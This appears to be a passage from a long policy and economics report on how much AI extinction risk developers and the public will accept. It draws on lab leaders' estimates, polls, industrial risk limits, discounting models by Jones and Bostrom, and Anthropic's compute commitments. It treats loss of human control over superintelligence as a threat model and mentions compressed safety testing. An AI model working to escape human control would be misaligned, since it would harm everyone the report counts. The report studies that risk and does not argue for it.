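The most specific estimate came in September 2026 from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. He put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, in support of Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just quit. Hubinger added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) under human control, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports.

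Other leaders avoid numbers. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but said he is optimistic. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that any figure would be falsely precise, but the risk was not zero and probably not negligible. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

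These people are not all estimating the same thing. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Hubinger's figure covers ten years and Amodei's has no deadline. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, makes a conditional prediction. He expects that if developers build superintelligence without better ways to align it, "we will permanently lose control of it."

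Some people read Hubinger's post as fear marketing before Anthropic's stock-market listing. A developer might exaggerate the danger of its product to convince investors that the product is powerful, but publicly saying that the company has no plan for controlling its future product would be an unlikely way to attract them.

### What a developer reveals by carrying on

A leader who thinks there is a 25% chance of catastrophe and keeps building seems willing to accept a risk of at least 25%. If the leader had no rivals and no private prize, that would mean they considered a catastrophe at most three times as bad as success is good (L ≤ 3G). The public in the running example considers it 99 times as bad.

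That inference is hasty, because Amodei's 25% covers the whole future of AI, while Anthropic decides about one system at a time. If the danger were spread evenly over ten generations of models, each would carry a risk of about 2.8%. Amodei's figure also includes the risk from what other companies do. Under the replacement formula, a leader who shared the public's values but thought rivals were certain to build a system with a 25% risk would accept any risk up to 25%. "Really, really badly" may also include outcomes less terrible than extinction, for which L is smaller.

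Someone who would accept at most a 1% risk of catastrophe, and who believed that stopping would cut the risk from 25% to nearly zero, would stop. A leader who carries on must therefore either tolerate much more than 1% or believe that stopping would do little to reduce the risk. Most developers give the second reason, which outsiders can't check from the risk estimate alone.

If 10% is shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, as Axios suggests it can be in another defence of the numbers, that strengthens the case for waiting. Suppose 10% means a nine-in-ten chance that a planned system is completely safe and a one-in-ten chance that it is lethal. A year of research that could establish which is true would then be worth a great deal.

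A developer could clear up much of this by publishing the most risk it will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 8% on defining its risk tolerance, because the company never explicitly stated one. The company instead described dangerous abilities, such as giving a non-expert enough help to reliably make and use a weapon of mass destruction. A threshold like that describes what a model can do, but not how likely the company thinks a disaster would be or what probability it would consider too high. The assessment recommends stating a maximum for each type of risk, ideally as the probability of a given number of deaths or amount of economic damage.

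### What researchers and forecasters think

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. Between 41% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment above 10%. For the plainest wording, the median was the 5% mentioned earlier and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

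The researchers' estimates depended more on the question's wording than they should have. The median was higher, at 10%, when researchers were asked only about disasters caused by a failure to control AI, even though the plain version already included those disasters. Each respondent saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the answers are evidently not careful calculations.

The answers depend even more on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to people attending a Harvard talk on the subject, and their median answer before the talk was around 50%. People who attend a talk about extinction are presumably more worried than average. The question also asked about AI developed "unimpeded", and the audience had seen two more years of progress.

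Professional forecasters have given much lower estimates. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts gave 3%. Superforecasters are good at short-term questions about politics and economics, but nobody has a record of predicting extinction. Both groups also expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 or later, but it reached that standard in 2025.

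Experts may disagree about the risk of catastrophe because the less worried ones know less about the dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with basic safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But their lack of concern could instead explain why they know less, since someone who finds the danger far-fetched has little reason to read about it.

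The company leaders who give numbers are more pessimistic than the median researcher, and far more pessimistic than the forecasters. If they are sincere, their reason for building AI can't be that they think it is unusually safe.

### What the public wants

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In late September, after the summer's hacking incidents and the public row over extinction, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported almost the same result from 2,140 adults: 64% said too fast, a quarter said about right and 8% said too slow. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too fast", by 76% to 54%.

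How much people say they want to slow AI development depends on the choices that pollsters offer. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in a September 2026 Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to pause development. In the same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options. Only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Apparently, many people who accept a pause when the main alternative is carrying on would prefer something milder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

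Support for caution also falls when the question states a drawback of caution. In December 2025, about eight in ten registered voters told Fox News that they wanted careful development, and two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The Politico pollsters asked whether it would be acceptable for the United States to fall behind other countries if that made AI safer. Only 43% accepted this, while 37% would take the risk to lead. The Politico figures come from *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, but its other numbers match Landymore's.

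Even asking that question means assuming that leading the race provides some safety in itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) dispute this in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, arguing that an American race to AGI could end in defeat, war or a loss of human control, and that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

None of these questions directly measures the risk people would tolerate, p\*, but the Politico poll gives a hint. According to Sputnik, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 48% wanted a pause. So at least 15% of respondents saw that much risk and still did not back a pause. Some of them may have been undecided, or may have thought that other countries would carry on regardless. But their answers are hard to reconcile with a firm limit of 1%.

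Other results suggest the public is less worried than the headlines imply. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken in May and June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, and extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group, well behind jobs and children. Perhaps people don't mean "likely" the way a forecaster would, or perhaps they see nothing a politician could do.

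Most people do not reject the technology. In a survey from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, and 35.6% agreed that its potential benefits would make it irresponsible not to create it. "AI" in that survey could mean anything from a chatbot to a superintelligence, so respondents could give these answers and still want frontier development to slow down.

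Liberals' and conservatives' opinions are also moving apart. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45% to 44%.

The most robust finding is that people want someone other than AI companies to judge what is safe enough. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. *Public Citizen's AI Polling Memo* (2026), from a group that campaigns for regulation, cites a similar September 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% wanted the government to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly.

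Economists can work out how much risk people ought to accept, given assumptions about what they value. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner acting for everybody would give up 70% or more of each year's consumption to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction. The model assumes that extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer. If its value fell faster than assumed, the planner would either refuse to build the technology or give up almost everything to make it safe. No pollster has asked voters whether they would accept a sacrifice close to that size.

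### Limits on other hazards

Some governments have published limits on how much danger a company may impose on other people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A member of the public should face no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of being killed by an industrial hazard, and a worker no more than 1 in 1,000. The regulator considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between that level and the upper limits, companies must keep reducing the risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they were worth.

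The United States sets even stricter limits on nuclear power. Under the safety goals that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death, an increase of roughly 1 in 2 million a year.

Estimates of the danger from AI can be converted into yearly averages and set against the British limit for the public.

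| Whose estimate | Chance of catastrophe | Average per year | Multiple of the 1 in 10,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% within 100 years | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% within ten years | Over 1 in 100 | Over 100 |

Whether frontier AI falls within an acceptable risk limit depends more on whose estimate is used than on which limit is chosen. It would fall within the limit on the superforecasters' odds and far exceed it on those of Anthropic's own head of alignment science. The researchers' figure includes permanent disempowerment, which might leave people alive.

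There are good reasons to distrust this comparison between industrial risk limits and estimates of AI risk. Engineers estimate the danger from a reactor using failure rates for its pumps and valves, while the figures for AI are opinions. The British limits apply to particular workplaces and sites, but the AI estimates cover a whole industry over decades. Other power stations can replace a nuclear plant, whereas AI might cure most diseases and no available alternative could. About one person in 130 dies each year worldwide. If AI halved that rate, each person's yearly risk of death would fall by about 1 in 260, enough to offset an equal yearly risk of extinction. By this calculation, a selfish person could accept an extinction risk of nearly 4% over a decade, far above any industrial limit.

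That calculation assumes that AI will deliver a benefit nobody has yet seen, and that a slower, safer route would not. It also counts extinction as no worse than the same number of separate deaths. Regulators don't weigh even much smaller disasters that way. The Health and Safety Executive considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 people at once intolerable if its probability is above 1 in 5,000 a year, and most people would presumably want a far lower limit for one that killed everybody.

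The Manhattan Project offers at least one precedent for a limit on extinction risk. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, its physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Compton believed he was racing Nazi Germany, so he had as strong a reason as anyone has had to argue that a rival would go ahead if he stopped. The physicist Hans Bethe disputed Buck's account, saying that calculations had shown ignition to be impossible.

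People also accept more danger when they choose it. The engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), estimated that people tolerate voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones with similar benefits. Later researchers questioned the size of that ratio, but the distinction applies well to AI. Anthropic's researchers have read the arguments, chosen the work and can resign, as Coxon did, while everyone else faces the same danger without having agreed to it.

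### Why the least worried developer moves first

Even if every developer had the public's values, the industry could still take too much risk. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each judges it separately, the step happens as soon as one of them thinks it worthwhile. That person is likely to be whoever has most underestimated the danger.

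Suppose no developer is greedy or reckless, and each would refuse to build a system if it estimated the risk above 5%. The system's true risk is 10%. The developers' estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Each developer then has a 16% chance of wrongly putting the risk below 5%. The chance that at least one does so is 58% with five developers and 82% with ten.

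If the five developers pooled their estimates and acted on the average, the chance of a mistaken go-ahead would fall to about 1%. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a similar approach, which they call the principle of conformity. Under this principle, people in this position should share what they know, follow a group decision, or at least be slower to act when others who could act have held back. The benefit is smaller if everyone relies on the same flawed tests, because averaging doesn't remove a shared mistake.

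The unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes. If every government had to approve a new system, the most pessimistic government could block one that was worth building. A majority vote prevents the most optimistic or most pessimistic party from deciding alone, but competing companies don't usually vote on one another's products.

This theory predicts that the people building frontier AI should be unusually optimistic about it, yet the leaders who have published estimates of the risk put it higher than most researchers do. Selection may instead favour people who are optimistic about their own company's ability to make AI go better. Someone who puts the overall risk at 25% but believes that a careful company could cut it to 20% has a reason to found one. If several potential founders reason this way, those who most overestimate their own influence are the most likely to go ahead. Selection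 could also favour people who value success more or mind disaster less, and the published estimates aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### How honest disagreement distorts advice

A developer that differs from the public only in its beliefs can still be a poor source of information. *Opinions as Incentives* (2009), by the economists Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik, shows this with a model in which an adviser and a decision-maker want the same thing but start with different opinions. The adviser decides how hard to look for evidence and can hide what it finds but not falsify it.

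Suppose that before any tests, the public expects a new system's danger to be 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the developer expects 0.4. If both give a test result and their original opinion equal weight, a result of 0.7 would raise the public's estimate to 0.65 and the developer's to 0.55. The developer sincerely thinks a caution level of 0.55 is best for everybody. If it publishes the result, the public will choose 0.65. If it withholds the result and the public assumes there was none, the public will stay at 0.6, which is closer to the level the developer thinks is right.

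So the developer hides the result because it believes this is better for the public. It would hide any result between 0.6 and 1 and publish anything lower. A company with a financial bias would behave in much the same way. Once the public realizes this, it will treat silence as bad news and choose a level of caution above 0.6, which gives the developer a reason to publish more.

Disagreement also has an advantage, which is that it gives the developer a reason to test a lot. A developer that expects the danger to be 0.4 expects honest testing to move the public toward its own estimate. A developer that shared the public's estimate but wanted less caution would expect tests, on average, to leave that estimate unchanged. Che and Kartik conclude that a decision-maker can do better with an adviser who disagrees than with one who doesn't, because the adviser's extra effort can outweigh the loss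 of the evidence the adviser conceals.

The two problems need different remedies. Better tests, and a rule that companies must publish every result, reduce a difference of opinion about the danger. When both sides give the test half the weight, their original disagreement of 0.20 shrinks to 0.10, and if the test were good enough to deserve 90% of the weight, it would shrink to 0.02. These measures don't reduce a bias that comes from a private prize, because a developer that wants caution 0.10 lower than the public does will still want that when both know the exact danger.

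Penalties for causing a disaster deter the most optimistic developers least, even though those developers may most need deterring. A fine of 100 has an expected cost of 5 to a developer that puts the chance of disaster at 5%, but only 0.5 to one that sincerely puts it at 0.5%. A rule that requires particular precautions before release applies regardless of the developer's estimate.

People may also take a long time to agree, even with better evidence. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 experts and forecasters spend weeks discussing why they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much. The participants also looked for events in the next few years that should change their minds, but they expected one of the best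 they found to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

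## How heavily each side counts the future

Two people can agree about the danger and consider a catastrophe equally bad, yet disagree about whether to wait three years for more safety work. The one who gives less weight to the future loses more by waiting. Economists measure this weight with a *discount rate*, the percentage by which someone reduces the value of a gain or loss for each year it lies in the future. At 2% a year, a benefit of $100 a year from now is worth about $98 today.

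### Why anyone counts later benefits for less

Some people simply want good things sooner, which economists call pure time preference. Estimates of discount rates vary widely. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by an average of 33% a year, while models of whole economies typically use about 5%. A benefit three years away loses 14% of its value at 5% and more than half at 33%.

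Even a patient investor may dislike waiting. If similar investments pay 15% a year, money that arrives in three years is worth about a third less than money today. Part of that 15% compensates the investor for the risk that the company fails rather than for waiting, but the full rate still makes any delay expensive.

Leaving out people who are not yet born has a similar effect, though it involves no yearly rate. About 170,000 people die every day. If AI could prevent all those deaths, about 186 million people, or 2.3% of everyone alive, would die during a three-year wait. That is a large loss to someone who counts only people living now. Someone who cares equally about everyone in the next thousand years would see the same delay as losing only 0.3% of the benefits, and might gladly accept that for a safer start.

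### What a three-year delay is worth

Suppose a developer could release a system today or spend three years making it completely safe. If the benefit is worth 1 today, a three-year delay lowers its present value to 1/1.02³, or 0.94, at a discount rate of 2%, and to 1/1.15³, or 0.66, at 15%.

In the running example, a catastrophe is a loss of 99, so releasing the system today with a risk of p is worth 1 − 100p. Waiting is worth 0.94 or 0.66, depending on the discount rate. Setting the two options equal gives the largest added risk that is justified at each rate.

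| | 2% a year | 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Value today of the delayed benefit | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Added risk worth taking if a catastrophe costs 99 | 0.06% | 0.34% |
| Added risk worth taking if a catastrophe costs only the benefit | 5.8% | 34% |

For eight billion people, a 0.06% risk means about 5 million expected deaths, and a 0.34% risk means about 27 million. If the later release still carried a 0.5% risk, the added risk worth taking would halve in both cases where the loss from a catastrophe is 99, because there would be less to gain from releasing the system at all.

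The last row describes an investor who thinks only about money and would lose only the expected profit in a catastrophe. Raising the required return from 2% to 15% multiplies the acceptable risk by about six, but ignoring the other losses multiplies it by a hundred. A high required return is therefore most dangerous in someone who also ignores the harm to everyone else.

### Trading growth against extinction

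The economist Charles Jones, whose work Barnett used to defend rapid development, studied a planner who cares about everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. The planner decides how many years to run the AI before stopping for good.

One more year of using the AI brings 10% more consumption and a 1% chance of losing everything. The trade is worthwhile if a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at around $250,000, about six times average annual consumption, so the planner starts using the AI. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and the planner stops when it is worth ten times as much.

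How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Jones also tries a risk-aversion coefficient (γ) of 2, which means each doubling adds half as much as the one before. With a coefficient of 3, each doubling adds a quarter as much as the one before.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
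|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never uses the AI under any of these assumptions, because using it is worthwhile only while a year of life is worth less than five years' consumption, and a year of life is already worth six. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up".

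The discount rate doesn't appear in this rule. Jones assumes that the growth and the danger both arrive at once and that their effects last forever, so a higher rate shrinks the gain and the loss by the same proportion. A developer that discounts the future heavily could still choose the same number of years as a patient public.

### What changes if AI lengthens lives

Discounting matters in Jones's second model, where benefits build up over time. The planner faces a one-time risk of extinction when AI arrives, and consumption then grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. With a risk aversion of 2, the planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9%. Unlimited consumption would raise that limit to only 7.1%.

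This is because well-being has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, a year of life is now worth 6 and could never be worth more than 7, no matter how rich people became. If consumption otherwise stayed at today's level, the planner would accept a risk of up to 14% to reach the ceiling immediately. But ordinary growth would produce half of that gain anyway, in present-value terms, which halves the limit to about 7%.

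This ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives. If AI also halved the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the planner would accept a 29% risk with 10% growth, or a 30% risk with unlimited consumption. Jones explains that longer life and extinction are "in the same units", because both change how long people live.

The next table applies Jones's formula for unlimited consumption to three discount rates. The rates include a 1% yearly chance of death and subtract the birth rate. Jones calculated the first two rows, and the third uses a rate of 15%.

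| Discount rate | Risk accepted if AI only makes people richer | Risk accepted if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55% | 3.1% | 91% |
| 2% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 15% | 12.6% | 15.5% |

If AI only makes people richer, impatient planners take more risk, because they care less about the long future that extinction would destroy. If AI lengthens lives, they take less risk, because most of the extra years are far away and they put little value on them. A developer that discounts the future at 15% would therefore accept more risk than a public that discounts it at 2% if AI only raises incomes, but less if it lengthens lives.

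The 91% figure depends on the model's odd assumption that births continue at the same rate when people live longer, which makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example without that assumption or any discounting, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, but acknowledges that many people disagree. The model omits any benefit from safety research during a delay. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* includes such research, and corrected code from August 2025 shows that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

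Patience has a clearer effect on dangers that appear long after AI is released. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner with moderate risk aversion and AI-driven growth of 30% a year would accept certain extinction if it were at least 118 years away at a discount rate of 5%, or at least 613 years away at 1%. The same planner would tolerate only a 0.2% to 0.3% risk of immediate extinction at either rate. Developers who discount heavily may therefore differ from the public most over slow dangers, such as gradually handing control of the economy to AI.

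### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a roughly 0.3% risk of death. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

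The ideal amount to spend is lower, because money cannot remove all the danger. Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, half of which no amount of spending could eliminate. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

This calculation places no value on future generations, so even a public that cares only about itself has reason to spend heavily on safety. If society also cares about a future population the size of today's, the best figure rises to 29.5%.

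Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the danger and how well spending reduces it. In the selfish version, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the simulations, generally because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it, and at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them. For the United States, 1% of GDP is about $290 billion a year, more than four times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, so developers could hardly fund this alone.

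Jones notes that the labs' actions impose huge externalities. A developer would therefore spend less on safety than the public wants even if both discounted the future equally.

### Whether fear of doom makes people impatient

Someone who expects the world to end soon has less reason to save for old age. In Growiec and Prettner's paradox, acknowledging a higher risk of extinction likewise makes people more impatient, so long-term investments become less attractive, including investments in preventing extinction.

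In this model, a purely selfish person discounts the future by the yearly chance of their own death plus the yearly chance of extinction. People who care about their descendants discount less for their own deaths, because their children will live on. If the population is stable and they value their descendants' well-being as much as their own, they discount only for the risk of extinction, which would kill their descendants too.

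If such a family raises its estimate of the extinction risk from 1% to 3% a year, a benefit due in 20 years falls from 82% of its full value to 54%. The family sees more danger, yet has less reason to start a project that takes 20 years to produce benefits.

Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for people who believe a particular measure would reduce the risk. This exception is large, since people rarely pay for safety measures they expect to fail. In Jones's spending model, where safety measures work, doubling the risk from 1% to 2% raises optimal spending from 15.8% of GDP to 23.2%. The paradox is more convincing for people who think catastrophe is likely and that nothing they do will prevent it. A developer who believes rivals will continue regardless could easily think this.

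Competition can push developers to hurry even if they are perfectly patient. Tan points out that neither side's discount rate affects the incentive to release AGI before a rival.

### The best timing for people now alive

Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to extinction risk, makes the strongest case for speed that doesn't rely on profit. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The analysis counts only people alive today and assumes that AI will cure ageing if all goes well.

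Bostrom assumes that the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and could expect to live another 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, it still raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to those 40, the limit would be 33%.

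That comparison assumes the only choices are launching now and never launching. Usually a developer can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose the risk from launching is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes about 2 percentage points of risk, but the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying in that year and missing the launch. Since the launch might have killed them anyway, the expected loss from waiting is also about 2 percentage points. The gain and loss nearly balance, and the best delay under Bostrom's formula is only eight months.

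Discounting can lengthen or shorten the wait. These figures apply the same method to different discount rates:

| Discount rate | Best delay if life afterwards is as good as now | Best delay if life afterwards is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 months | 6 months |
| 3% | 2.6 years | None |
| 15% | 7.9 years | None |

If AI only lengthens life, impatient people should wait longer to launch it, because they care more about surviving the next few years than about living for centuries. If life after the launch is much better, they want that better life to start sooner.

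Bostrom also finds that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. With no discounting and no change in quality of life, someone who expects to live another 60 years should wait about four years in this example. Someone with five years left should want to launch immediately, even if the risk were 60%.

Bostrom advises moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the actual system to study. In many of the cases he examines, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. But he warns that a badly designed pause could drive work underground or into military programmes, or become permanent, and he doesn't endorse any particular policy.

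In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations and most of what people care about besides their own well-being. He suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence.

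Other critics worried that people would use a narrow calculation as a general argument for speed. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that counting only existing people was not necessarily the right view, but could be part of a more plausible one. That is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but it also means that nobody should read 97% as the risk the public ought to accept.

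### Which side is in more of a hurry

Dario Amodei has personal reasons for wanting AI's medical benefits soon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and many patients would share his wish for those cures to come quickly.

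Yet Amodei wrote this in an essay that calls for slower progress, arguing that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. If AI could prevent every death, about 124 million people would die during a two-year delay who could have been saved. On a simple count of people alive today, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by at least 1.6 percentage points to save as many lives. Amodei may expect a larger reduction, or may also be thinking of future generations.

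Haggstrom, writing about an earlier essay, thought Amodei's main motives were glory and ambition, more than money. A leader who wants to be the one who brings about a cure for cancer may resent a delay that patients would accept for a safer treatment. Outsiders can't easily tell this ambition from concern for the patients, since both lead to the same public statements.

The public isn't uniformly patient either. Growiec and Prettner cite experiments suggesting that many people discount by more than the 15% an investor might require, though they stress that these estimates are very uncertain. Governments discount future benefits when they plan roads and flood defences, and Britain's Treasury has long used a standard rate of 3.5% a year. Politicians must win elections every few years, so they may discount a benefit twenty years away by more than any official rate.

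Some founders may care about the distant future more than voters do. A founder who also counts the people who would never be born, as in the earlier example, puts the loss from extinction at 999 and tolerates a risk of only 0.1%, and so is more cautious than the public. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) likewise finds that selfish people who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than would be right for humanity.

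But caring about the distant future can also make winning seem more important. Suppose the same founder believes the long-term future would be 1% better if their own company, rather than a rival, built superintelligence. That 1% is worth about 10 on the same scale, so the founder's private prize (W) is 10 and they tolerate a risk of 11/1,010, or 1.1%. This small difference cancels out all the extra caution that came from caring about the distant future.

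No major developer has published the discount rate it uses when deciding whether to delay a model, and developers' conduct doesn't reveal one. A company that releases a model early might be impatient, afraid of a rival or convinced that the model is safe. A company that spends billions on data centres years before they pay off is patient in one sense, but may still refuse to delay a product by three months. *The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that lab leaders' public appearances and careers point to unusually little fear of existential risk. That is an impression rather than a measurement, and it is little evidence of how patient they are.

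Internal records could provide better evidence. If a company's board had weighed a three-month delay against a particular reduction in risk, its decision would show roughly how much added safety it required to accept the delay. Outsiders would still need to know how much weight the board gave to lost sales, to a rival's progress and to people having to wait longer for the benefits.

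## Commercial deadlines

A developer that cares about the future as much as the public does may still feel it has to launch this month. A rival may be about to release a model, investors may be deciding whether to put in more money, or computing capacity the company ordered years ago may be about to arrive and require payment. While an impatient company loses about the same amount from each month of delay, a company with a deadline may lose almost nothing from a month's delay in January and a great deal from one in June.

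At a discount rate of 2% a year, a one-month delay lowers the value of a benefit by about 0.17%. In the running example, a month of work that would make a system completely safe is therefore worth skipping only if the risk is below about 0.0017%. If the developer would also lose 10% of its gain by missing a launch date, because customers would sign with a rival, its threshold for skipping the work rises to about 0.1%. That is roughly sixty times higher, though its discount rate has not changed.

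The public loses much less from the missed date, since those customers still get an AI system from someone else. Most of the pressure is therefore private, like W, but it appears only around certain dates. A company with a deadline will find a safety warning less convincing in the week before a launch than at other times, whereas a company that is merely impatient should react to the same warning the same way all year.

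### Computing power bought in advance

Anthropic's prospectus shows how financing can create this pressure. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company has committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Anthropic owes much of this money regardless of how much its customers use, and many of those customers can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, it had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future sales, or $1 for every $44 it had promised to cloud providers.

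Anthropic tells investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to pay these bills, and that it expects its growth to slow. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that if the company misses some payments, it could also default on other agreements, have to repay debts early and lose access to the computers it runs on.

A bill that is due whenever a model launches is a reason to launch early only if a delay could leave the company unable to pay. For example, if Anthropic owes $10 billion next quarter whether it releases a model in March or April, and can pay in either case, the bill gives it no reason to choose March. In October 2026 Anthropic was far from being unable to pay its bills. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand and had taken in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of the year.

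Anthropic's cloud commitments alone equal about seven years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. If demand fell, the minimum payments would eat into its cash, and a company close to bankruptcy has little money left to lose. In the formula for tolerated risk, a smaller potential loss (L) raises the limit on the risk the company will accept. Anthropic might therefore be able to afford a long safety delay today but not in two years.

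Anthropic is trying to reduce the mismatch by offering business customers lower prices for multi-year contracts with minimum spending. Buying less computing power would also have been risky, since the company admits it has underestimated its needs before. It also warns investors that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, but this warning doesn't commit it to wait for those measures.

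### Less time to test

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside experts days to test new models for danger, instead of months, as before. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a newer reasoning model. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities weren't discovered until two months into testing.

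OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can save time on questions that testers already know to ask, but it helps less with unexpected abilities, which a tester might not find until the second month.

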